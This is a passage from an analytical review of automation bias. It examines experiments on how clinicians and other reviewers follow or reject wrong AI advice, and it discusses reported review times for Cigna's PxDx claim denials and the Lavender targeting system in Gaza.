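False alarms would also make up a larger share of flagged scans in routine work than in the experiment, where the software had marked something on every scan and half of the scans had only true findings. At a base rate of 2%, with the accuracy that Kim and colleagues take from earlier research, about 16% of all scans would produce a false alarm and fewer than 2% a true one, so only about one flag in ten would be correct. (They report one in nine, but their inputs give one in ten.) With so many false alarms,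 alert fatigue could become a greater danger than over-trust.

### How far experience protects

Wrong advice usually affects less experienced people more, but studies disagree about how much protection experience gives. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents in Turkey decided what to do about 15 invented breast cases, each with an estimated cancer risk that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers made two versions of each case, one with a suitable estimate and one with a misleading one, and each resident saw only one version. Because the same cases appeared with both kinds of estimate, the misleading estimates could not have been paired with harder cases.

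Early-stage residents chose the right management, such as a biopsy or a routine check a year later, in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was suitable and 45.3% when it was misleading. Advanced residents did so in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases, respectively. The advanced residents seem to have recognised the misleading estimates. Their median confidence in the AI's estimate fell from 5 out of 5 to 1, while that of the early-stage residents fell only from 4 to 3.

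This result seems to conflict with the mammography experiment, where radiologists with an average of more than 15 years' experience did much worse with wrong advice. One likely reason is that the residents could check the advice more easily. They read written descriptions of the images, so someone else had already found and described the abnormality. A misleading risk estimate was also at least 33 percentage points away from the suitable one, so a trained resident could see that it didn't fit the description. The radiologists in the mammography experiment had to interpret the images themselves, and the choice between two BI-RADS categories is often a matter of judgement. In the aneurysm study, specialists could also check false alarms easily, because the software marked a particular vessel.

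If so, experience protects people mainly when it gives them a quick way to tell that the advice is wrong. Without one, a specialist may do little better than a beginner on a doubtful image.

The evidence that people follow a machine mostly on difficult cases is weak. Among early-stage residents in the Turkish experiment, misleading estimates lowered accuracy by 24 points on intermediate cases, 28 points on benign ones and 44 points on malignant ones, where it fell from 92% to 48%. The fall was smallest on the intermediate cases, where residents should have had the most doubt. But each percentage comes from only 25 decisions, and Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found no significant difference between case types in how often residents adopted the AI's wrong answer.

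In the aneurysm study, most of the ratings that rose with AI were for sections of artery that doctors had confidently cleared when they read without it. The doctors may have given these sections little thought until the software marked them, and then found something odd there.

### Explanations and training

A study led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan tested whether showing people the machine's reasons helps them recognise wrong advice instead of following it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes the study, which involved several hundred clinicians in 13 American states. They read about patients in hospital with acute breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time.

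| Advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Deliberately biased AI | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased AI lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with no AI. Adding an explanation recovered only 2.2 of those points, a gain that could be due to chance. Explanations also added 1.5 points when the AI was not biased. They did not make clinicians much more sceptical of the biased AI in particular, as a good safeguard would. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographic characteristics, so many may not have known what to look for.

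Other studies of explanations have conflicting results. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in which heatmaps cut the share of biased decisions among junior radiologists from 41.7% to 20.0%. With heatmaps, senior radiologists still made biased decisions in about one in six of the cases that the experimenters had manipulated. In the radiography study, by contrast, heatmaps lowered accuracy on examinations that showed an abnormality from 65.9% to 57.6%. Accuracy rose to 72.4% once participants saw the AI's yes-or-no answer. That AI was wrong on 9 of 21 examinations, so its heatmaps may often have drawn attention to the wrong part of the image.

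A written explanation may not make wrong advice any safer. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians tried to diagnose rare blood diseases unaided, again after seeing a language model's answer, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from about 6 to more than 5,800.

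Training in how AI works doesn't guarantee protection either. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of physicians using OpenAI's language model ChatGPT-4o. As Sánchez describes the completed trial, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI worked through six written cases. One group could consult the model's unmodified suggestions, and the other could consult suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors for three of the cases. The second group reasoned less accurately.

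The two groups worked on the same six cases, so differences in case difficulty can't explain the result. But the trial compared wrong advice with ordinary advice rather than with unaided work, so its result combines the harm from errors with the loss of useful help. Physicians could also choose whether to consult the model, so the result depends on how often they did as well as on how far they believed its answers. This choice makes the trial more like everyday use than one that shows advice on every screen. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

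People may defer to human advice in much the same way. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell about as much in both cases.

### When doctors rejected wrong advice

Doctors are much better at resisting some wrong advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 physicians in a mock intensive-care room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six simulated patients with sepsis, the physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw what they believed was an AI's recommendation, and then chose again. The recommendation was unsafe for two of the six patients because it called for far too much or too little of one or both treatments.

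The researchers asked the physicians whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% given in the abstract as the share of unsafe recommendations rejected includes cases in which physicians only asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Stopping a safe recommendation wasn't necessarily a mistake, because doctors disagree about the best doses in sepsis and these physicians chose widely different ones before they saw any advice.

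Physicians probably found the unsafe advice easier to reject because the doses were extreme and they had already committed to doses of their own, which they could compare with the AI's. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their strict definition of unsafe doses may have raised the rate at which physicians stopped them. A smaller error would have been harder to notice and could still have harmed a patient.

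The researchers allowed about seven minutes per patient, an estimate from rehearsals, and did not hurry anyone. Physicians would still have let about one in six unsafe recommendations go ahead, so haste can't be the only reason people accept bad advice.

Physicians who reject a recommendation may still be influenced by it. The researchers calculated how far each physician's dose moved towards the AI's, as a share of the distance between the two doses. This share did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. The average shift in the dose of the blood-pressure drug was larger after unsafe recommendations (0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute) than after safe ones (0.01), presumably because the unsafe doses were further from what physicians had chosen. Recording only whether physicians accepted or rejected the advice would have missed this influence.

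Junior physicians dealt with uncertainty by seeking a second opinion, which they wanted in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior physicians. Counting those requests, the two groups stopped or referred similar shares of the unsafe recommendations (94% and 91%). In a hospital, that protection would depend on a senior colleague being free. The nurse also tried to talk each physician out of one decision about an unsafe recommendation, and two junior physicians who had decided to stop it changed their minds.

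Doctors can also reject correct advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One possible explanation is that physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, though the trial did not test this.

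Reviewers can reject a false alarm more easily than they can notice a missing one, because a flag shows them where to look. In a British eye-tracking experiment reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), breast-screening readers handled false flags well, but their median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed was 39% with AI support and 71% without it.

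## Experiments on workload, time pressure and attention

Reviewers often decide within seconds, and many follow wrong advice, but this doesn't prove that haste causes the errors. The physicians in the intensive-care experiment let some unsafe recommendations through even though nobody hurried them. To test whether less time increases over-reliance, researchers have to vary the time or workload while keeping the cases and advice comparable.

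### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts first worked without AI, then repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from a real AI program, which was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

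An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. In 29 others, correct advice led an expert to fix a mistake. Because the 560 estimates include those where the AI was right, experts must have abandoned more than 7% of their correct answers when the advice was wrong.

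| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Average error, all unaided estimates | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error, all AI-assisted estimates | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. Both findings are uncertain. With only 19 cases in each condition, the true rate under the time limit could have been about four percentage points higher or lower than the rate without it. The researchers did not test the difference in severity for statistical significance, and by a simple calculation, a gap that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

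*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same data to estimate how much weight the experts gave to the AI's figure, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it. The weight was 0.41 without the time limit and 0.48 with it. An expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would move up by about 8 percentage points without the limit and about 10 with it. A related measure of reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the time limit, and that increase was statistically significant.

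Some of the increase could have occurred even if the experts relied on the AI no more than before. Their unaided estimates were less accurate under time pressure, and an unreliable first estimate is a poorer predictor of what the same person will say two weeks later. No group re-read the images without AI, so the study can't show how many of the changes of mind, including the 38 overturned answers, would have happened without it.

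Relying more on the AI under time pressure did little harm on average. The experts' average error was 12.2 points with AI and a ten-second limit, compared with 13.6 points alone with no limit. Practice may have helped, since the AI round always came second. But someone with less time to form a view has good reason to give more weight to another estimate, if it is reasonably accurate.

A countdown also differs from a heavy workload. As Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, pathologists in practice are short of time because they have many specimens, and they can decide which ones to review quickly. Pathologists normally make this kind of estimate at a glance, so ten seconds may not have been much of a constraint. Experiments in other fields have had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one by Rice and colleagues in which people depended more on automation under time pressure, and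 one by Rieger and Manzey in which they depended on it less. The results may differ because consulting the machine saves time in some tasks and takes it up in others.

### When alerts become frequent

In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, Baysari, Zheng and colleagues varied the workload instead of the time allowed. They recruited 127 university students who had never used prescribing software and asked them to order 60 drugs for fictional patients as quickly as possible. Alerts appeared on 10%, 50% or 80% of the orders, depending on the group. Every student then ordered 20 more drugs and saw the same ten alerts, half of which pointed to a real error. The right response was to cancel the order if the error was real and to override the alert if it wasn't. The results come from these ten alerts.

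| Share of the first 60 orders with an alert | Median dwell time afterwards | Correct responses afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.6 s | 86.7% |
| 50% | 10.8 s | 91.1% |
| 80% | 10.2 s | 86.2% |

Students who had seen the most alerts spent about a third less time on each one than those who had seen the fewest, but were about as accurate. Across all three groups, time spent on an alert did not predict whether the response was correct (p = 0.9). A hospital that judged quality by review time would have overrated the students who had seen the fewest alerts.

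Even so, the result doesn't mean that any dwell time is long enough. A student who overrode every alert unread would have been right half the time. These students were right 88% of the time, so most of them must have been reading the alerts, and ten seconds was apparently enough time to do so. At Duke, the median inpatient pop-up closed in 2.4 seconds, and the experiment can't show how accurate responses are at that speed.

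The study also doesn't show that time spent on an alert is useless. Careful people may take longer, but so may confused people, and difficult alerts may both take longer and cause more mistakes. These influences could cancel out. To measure the effect of time itself, the researchers would have had to assign some students more time on the same alert.

The students were much more likely to respond correctly when they had to override an alert than when they had to cancel an order. Baysari and colleagues suggest that overriding was more rewarding because it let students finish their list, and nobody told them when they had let an error through. Doctors face a similar incentive. The share of relevant alerts in the first part of the experiment made no difference to dwell time or accuracy, perhaps because students without feedback couldn't tell how good the alerts were. Dwell time fell as the number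 of alerts rose, whether or not the alerts were relevant, although alert fatigue is usually blamed on irrelevant ones.

Time is more informative when researchers also record how people use it, as Lyell and colleagues did in the prescribing experiment described earlier. Fewer participants opened the relevant drug references when the software was wrong than when they had no software. Less checking was associated with more omission and commission errors, but the statistical evidence is modest (p = 0.035 and 0.045), and the researchers did not assign anyone to check more or less.

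Total review time can even give the wrong impression. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-based hiring, the researchers warned one group that the system made errors. In the first task, that group spent an average of 121 seconds on one level of the applicant data, compared with 234 seconds in the control group. But it spent longer on the more detailed view of that level, 74 seconds compared with 48, and clicked more on both. An auditor who saw only total time would have thought the warned group was less careful. Times varied so much between individuals that the averages are only a rough guide.

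### Doing too much, or checking something difficult

In early aviation experiments such as Skitka's, participants did several tasks at once, and human factors specialists generally came to see automation bias as a product of multitasking. On that view, a reviewer who only had to read one case at a time should be fairly safe from it.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in their review *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias in single tasks too. These tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring equipment, and had high verification complexity, meaning that checking the machine's output took a lot of mental work. A pilot can check an engine warning by looking at a gauge, but a doctor checking a suggested diagnosis has to weigh the patient's symptoms, history and test results, which is nearly the same work as making the diagnosis unaided. Such a case has a large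 T in the earlier formula for the best checking time, and if T is large enough, the best checking time is zero.

Lyell and Coiera conclude that automation bias is associated with the mental load of a decision, and that multitasking is only one source of that load. Their evidence is indirect. The studies they reviewed reported the bias in very different ways, and few tested it against a control condition. Tasks that are hard to check may also differ from those that are easy to check in other ways, such as how much people know about the subject.

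*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested workload directly by varying the complexity of the prescribing tasks and interrupting some participants. Neither changed the number of automation bias errors. This counts against the idea that any extra load increases over-reliance. It is less of a problem for the idea that verification matters, because a complicated set of prescriptions can still contain an alert that is quick to check in a drug reference. Lyell and colleagues found that participants used references less when the decision support was wrong, in simple tasks as well as complex ones.

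The verification explanation also fits the Turkish experiment described earlier, in which advanced residents could easily check the advice. If easy checking is what protected them, giving reviewers fewer cases would help only when they used the extra time to examine evidence that could expose the machine's error.

### Where readers look

A time log records how long an image is on the screen, but not which parts of it the reader examined. Eye trackers show this by recording fixations, the pauses in which the eye rests on one spot. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, with and without AI.

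The radiologists took 29.4 seconds per case alone and 30.8 seconds with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. With AI, they spent more time looking at the area that contained the cancer (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4), and their fixations covered less of the breast (9.5% instead of 11.1%). They also distinguished cancers from healthy images more accurately. This way of searching is efficient if the AI marks the right place, but when the AI misses a cancer, the cancer lies in the part of the breast that radiologists now examine less.

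The British eye-tracking study mentioned earlier, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), tested such cases. Ten experienced readers from the national breast screening programme read 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with AI. The software marked suspicious areas and gave each a score out of 100. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

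| Measure | Unaided | With AI | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity, cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% | −45% |
| Fixations per second, same cases | 0.47 | 0.44 | −6% |
| Median specificity, AI false alarms | 21% | 39% | +86% |
| Length of a fixation, same cases | 0.56 s | 0.54 s | −4% |

(AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* attributes the shorter fixations to the cancers that the AI missed, but the researchers' own abstract places them in the false-alarm cases.)

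The changes in eye movements are statistically significant but tiny. Over a 25-second reading, 0.03 fewer fixations per second is less than one fixation. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib as saying that reduced search effort led to the undetected cancers. That could be true if the lost fixation would have landed on the cancer. But readers may also have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. The average fixation rate doesn't show which explanation is right, and the remedies differ, since more time would help only readers who had not yet looked in the right place.

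The readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round. They recalled fewer of the women whose cancers the AI had missed, and also fewer of the healthy women whose images it had marked. A low score on a mark may have reassured them. AuntMinnie describes a healthy mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked a false alarm on it when working alone, but only two did with AI. If readers treated weak marks as evidence against cancer, they could well have treated the absence of a mark the same way.

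Median reading times in the AI round ranged from 25 seconds for images with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. As in the German screening study, the difference may only mean that some images are easier to read than others.

The size of the fall in sensitivity isn't a reliable estimate for routine screening, because the researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test. The readers also had little experience of working with AI, so their reliance on it could change with practice.

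### When true cases are rare

Reviewers may miss problems in low-ranked cases because problems are rare there, whatever they think of the AI system. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes the classic experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people looked for a target in a series of images. People missed the target 7% of the time when half of the images contained it, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

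These misses could occur because people give up the search sooner or because they want more evidence before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, most of which tested base rates between 2% and 5%. Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but had no clear effect on their ability to tell a target from a distraction. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices.

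The true effect is probably smaller than 1.8. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which is a common sign of publication bias, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed for the analysis. The effect was also larger in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. Radiologists and claims reviewers rarely get such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the effect in their work.

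However, the effect does occur in clinics. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* compared mammogram readers in routine practice, where about 1% of cases had cancer, with readers in a laboratory test, where half did. Readers in practice missed cancers that readers in the laboratory found. The two settings differed in other ways, but the researchers point out that readers should have been more motivated when they believed they were treating real patients.

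Being more cautious about reporting rare conditions is often sensible, because it prevents false alarms. But this caution may also cause readers to miss a cancer in a low-ranked group, even without automation bias. A reader might miss it without ever seeing the AI's scores, having learned from experience that the group contained almost no cancers. To isolate the AI's influence, researchers would need unaided readings of a group in which cancer was equally rare.

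Ranking can lower the base rate among the cases that the software considers safe much more than it raises the rate among the rest. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, reports a calculation by Jeremy Wolfe, who led the classic experiment. If cancer is present in 0.4% of screening cases and software removes half of the cases, the rate among the rest rises only to 0.8%. In the control group of the German study, radiologists found about 600 cancers per 100,000 women overall but only 23 per 100,000 among the cases that the software would have tagged "normal". At that rate, a reader would see one detectable cancer in about 4,300 tagged cases, a far lower rate than in most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined.

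Machine errors seem to do more damage when targets are rare. Kunar cites experiments by Drew and colleagues in which people searched for a letter T among Ls with the help of computer marks. Incorrect marks hurt performance more when few displays contained a T. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* notes that correct marks reduce the misses that rarity causes. A good detection system could therefore reduce total misses while making its own misses harder for people to catch.

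In an experiment by Kunar, students trained to look for cancers in mammograms missed fewer overall when the software's marks appeared after their own first search than when they appeared with the image. Each condition had 1,000 mammograms, of which 100 contained a cancer. The software marked the cancer correctly in 60 of those 100, marked the wrong place in 20 and marked nothing in the other 20. The result suggests that an early mark interferes with the search itself. But Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of the image on their first look if they knew that computer marks would follow, so the software can affect even a search done before its marks appear.

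Unlike a label in a worklist, a mark on an image draws the eye to a particular place. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) used something closer to a worklist label, a message beside the mammogram about whether a cancer might be present. Changing the message affected how well people detected cancers, so a machine's verdict can influence a search without pointing to a location. However, each message concerned a single image and did not include that image's rank among the others.

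### The same case lower in the list

By the time reviewers reach a case low in a ranked worklist, they know that the machine gave it a low score, have found few true cases nearby and may be tired. Any of these could affect their review. An experimenter could separate the effects by placing the same case near the top for some reviewers and near the bottom for others, and by telling some of them that the order was random.

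None of the experiments above did this, so their evidence about rank position is indirect. The chest X-ray study at Changi General Hospital came closest, but it did not compare the accuracy of reports made in arrival order and in ranked order.

Research on the order of cases suggests that ranking might sometimes help. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin images, found that the base rate of disease and the feedback in one set of images had lasting effects on decisions about the next. Caruso and colleagues describe similar experiments in which a short run of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report the rare targets that followed. A reviewer who starts at the top of a ranked list, where true cases are common, might likewise be more willing to report true cases further down. Knowing that the cases further down have low scores would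 make the reviewer less willing. A reviewer who opens a separate tab of "normal" cases first, as some German radiologists could, would know that the scores were low but would not have just seen a run of true cases.

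## Review times in leaked documents, testimony and lawsuits

Some of the best-known review times come from journalists and lawyers rather than researchers, including 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna, an American health insurer, and about 20 seconds per bombing target in Gaza. Both figures describe real decisions with serious consequences, which experiments can't reproduce. But outsiders can't examine the data behind them, so it matters who supplied each figure and what it covers.

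### Cigna's batches of denials

In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the American investigative newsroom ProPublica described internal Cigna documents it had examined with The Capitol Forum. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment through a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

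PxDx applies a fixed rule and doesn't rank claims or estimate how likely each one is to be invalid. A team led by Alan Muney, then a Cigna executive, listed the tests and treatments that the company would accept for particular illnesses. If a claim's procedure and diagnosis match the list, the system can approve payment automatically. Otherwise it marks the claim for denial, and a medical director, one of the doctors Cigna employs to review claims, signs the refusal.

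According to former employees, the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to do 50. That is 0.2 seconds a claim, compared with an average of 1.2 seconds in the documents. The doctor may have been giving a rough figure, or the average in the documents may have included time spent on other steps. The article doesn't explain how Cigna measured the time.

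In either case, the time per claim is the time for a batch divided by the number of claims in it, so a figure of 1.2 seconds doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each claim for that long. A doctor who signs a batch unread doesn't look at any claim individually, however long the batch takes. A hospital's alert log, by contrast, times each pop-up separately.

The average also seems to reflect the work of only a few people. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, another handled more than 80,000 and a third denied more than 63,000, for a total of at least 264,000. If the headline figure covers the same two months, these three doctors signed most of the denials. At 1.2 seconds per claim, the busiest would have needed about 40 hours, or roughly an hour per working day.

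### Why the doctors didn't open the files

Cigna designed its process so that doctors could sign denials without looking at the evidence, which is why the documents don't measure automation bias. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims sent for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender. The same doctors might have rejected many of the system's denials if they had been given the files and time to read them.

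Muney told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors. If each review took five minutes, 300,000 claims would take 25,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for nearly 80 doctors.

Outside PxDx, Cigna paid many small claims without looking at them because this was cheaper than denying them. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which a nurse and a doctor checked, could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014, for example, Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate and sweating. It estimated in an internal presentation that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna added the test and began denying some of these claims in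 bulk while still paying the rest automatically, so doctors weren't reading them before or after the change.

The change shifted the cost of mistakes to patients. Cigna or the employer funding the plan bore the loss when Cigna paid a claim it could have refused, but the patient gets the bill when Cigna wrongly refuses one. The company then bears a cost only if the patient appeals or complains, and Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. In the model of checking described earlier, a reviewer whose employer bears little of the loss from a missed error has little reason to check, even if everyone involved knows exactly how often the system is wrong.

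Because so few patients were expected to appeal, successful appeals can't show how many denials were wrong. At a 5% appeal rate, about 285,000 of 300,000 denials would never be reviewed again. The patients who do appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so their success rate wouldn't apply to the rest.

One appeal in the article shows that a slower review can also go wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received a $350 bill for a blood test that confirmed he was short of vitamin D. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

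### Cigna's reply and the court rulings

Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. The company described PxDx as a way to speed up payment for routine screenings, and said it reviews these claims after the patient has received care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers in the documents. Cigna's account of faster payments and the former employees' account of faster denials can both be true, since the same list can be used to speed up payments and denials.

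Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Clarkson Law Firm's *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) repeats the figure of 1.2 seconds, but a footnote attributes it to ProPublica's article, so the lawsuit doesn't confirm it independently. The complaint also puts the share of policyholders who appeal at roughly 0.2%, far below Cigna's own estimate of 5%. The lower figure comes from a report on insurance plans sold through the public marketplaces, not from data on PxDx.

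Cigna (2024) asked the court to dismiss the case. It called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and argued that PxDx only identifies claims that a patient's plan doesn't cover. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It also denied the paragraph containing the 1.2-second figure, but didn't give a different figure. It admitted using PxDx to handle payment for "high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments" and to decide whether some services were medically necessary.

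Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued the main ruling so far, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna supplied evidence that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six named patients. Those three patients produced no contrary evidence, and Drozd dismissed their objections to the system. Patients evidently can't always tell whether software played a part in a refusal, so lawsuits are a poor guide to how often it does. Drozd also dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, but he allowed them to try again.

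Drozd let the challenge to the review process itself continue. The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used PxDx to make the denials. Drozd rejected that reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also allowed a claim under California law, reasoning that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on a request could not even be overseeing the algorithm.

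At this stage, a judge generally has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. Such a ruling decides only whether a legal claim is plausible, as Courthouse News Service explained. Drozd ruled that patients had grounds to sue if Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request, but he did not find that they did.

The evidence may become clearer before a trial. In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, lawyers for both sides reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Two of the six patients remained plaintiffs. The lawyers proposed that the patients ask in October 2026 to represent everyone affected by PxDx, and that written arguments on that request continue until March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. The two sides are sharing witnesses with a second lawsuit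 over PxDx in Connecticut, which Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023) lists as filed in November 2023. Cigna asked the court to dismiss that case too, again calling the article misleading.

### Twenty seconds per target

The figure of 20 seconds comes from *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), a +972 Magazine investigation of the Israeli military's use of an AI system called Lavender in Gaza. Abraham reported that the system had marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants whom the army could kill. The system produced a list of flagged people, so officers were reviewing flags one at a time.

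According to a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers general approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the intelligence behind each name or find out why the system had chosen it. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and reported personally spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, to make sure that the person was male. Common Dreams quotes a source identified as B., who described verifying a target for "just a few seconds" and said they did checks "at first". B.'s account suggests that the checks became lighter over time, but neither account includes a record of how long any review took.

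What officers check matters more than how long they take. An opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) repeats the investigation's claim that Lavender was wrong about 10% of its targets, including some people who had the same name as a member of Hamas or had inherited a member's phone number. Confirming that the target is male would rarely expose such a mistake, because a man who shares a militant's name passes the check. Suppose a list of 10,000 names includes 1,000 men marked in error. Officers could spend 20 seconds on each name, or about 56 hours, and remove none of the 1,000. Spending ten minutes per name on the same check wouldn't help either, because they would need to examine the evidence that connected each person with Hamas.

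As with Cigna, the reported problem is mainly what the organisation required. An officer who followed a rule to check only the target's sex was not necessarily overestimating Lavender's accuracy. B.'s remark about earlier checks could fit automation bias, if officers relaxed because the system had seemed reliable, but it could also fit pressure to approve targets faster or an order to stop checking. According to the investigation, as summarised by Fortune (2024), the army had previously allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment had identified the target as a senior Hamas operative, so the policy may have changed as well as the tool.

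The military disputes this account, saying that the computer's output is only advisory and people still make the key decisions, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer column. That doesn't settle how long reviews take, since an officer could make the final decision on an advisory flag in only 20 seconds.

Outsiders can't check either account because they don't have the lists, the review records or the cases in which officers rejected a name. According to The Conversation, the investigation and The Guardian's report relied on the same six unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence. Wide coverage in other outlets therefore adds no independent confirmation. The 20-second figure comes from one person's recollection of their own work. Other officers may have taken more or less time, and the sources may not be typical, since people who object to a practice are probably more willing to talk to a reporter.

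### How these figures compare with logs and experiments

| Figure | Who supplied it | What it covers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 s per claim | Cigna documents seen by ProPublica | Average over more than 300,000 denials | How Cigna measured the time; how many denials were wrong |
| 0.2 s per claim | One unnamed former Cigna doctor | Signing a batch of 50 | How typical the batch was |
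| About 20 s per target | One unnamed Israeli source | That person's own checks | Written records; other officers' times; rejected targets |

Reporters and their sources choose what to reveal and have good reason to pick the most alarming figure, whereas researchers who analyse a hospital's log normally count every event that meets a stated rule. Cigna's documents cover only denials through PxDx, and ProPublica notes that nobody outside the company knows how many claims the system approved. The 1.2-second figure therefore can't represent Cigna's reviews in general, let alone the insurance industry's.

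Published research also has a selection problem. A hospital has to agree before researchers can publish its logs, and an organisation that suspects its reviewers of approving everything unread has little reason to agree. Leaks and lawsuits may be the only way to learn about such organisations. Published logs could therefore make review look more careful than it usually is, and leaked figures less careful.

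Former Cigna employees could report that doctors didn't open the files, and the internal presentation shows what the company expected to save, neither of which can be learned from a timestamp. The employees' testimony is stronger evidence against Cigna's process than the 1.2 seconds, which alone might only mean that the decisions were easy.

Neither leak, however, provides the comparison needed to show automation bias. Nobody has taken a random sample of the Cigna denials, had doctors decide them with the full file and without seeing PxDx's output, and compared the results. This would show how many denials were wrong. To find out whether haste caused the errors, researchers would also have to give some doctors more time with the same files. For Lavender, even the first test would require secret intelligence and a reliable way to establish who was a militant.

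### What the law requires of a reviewer

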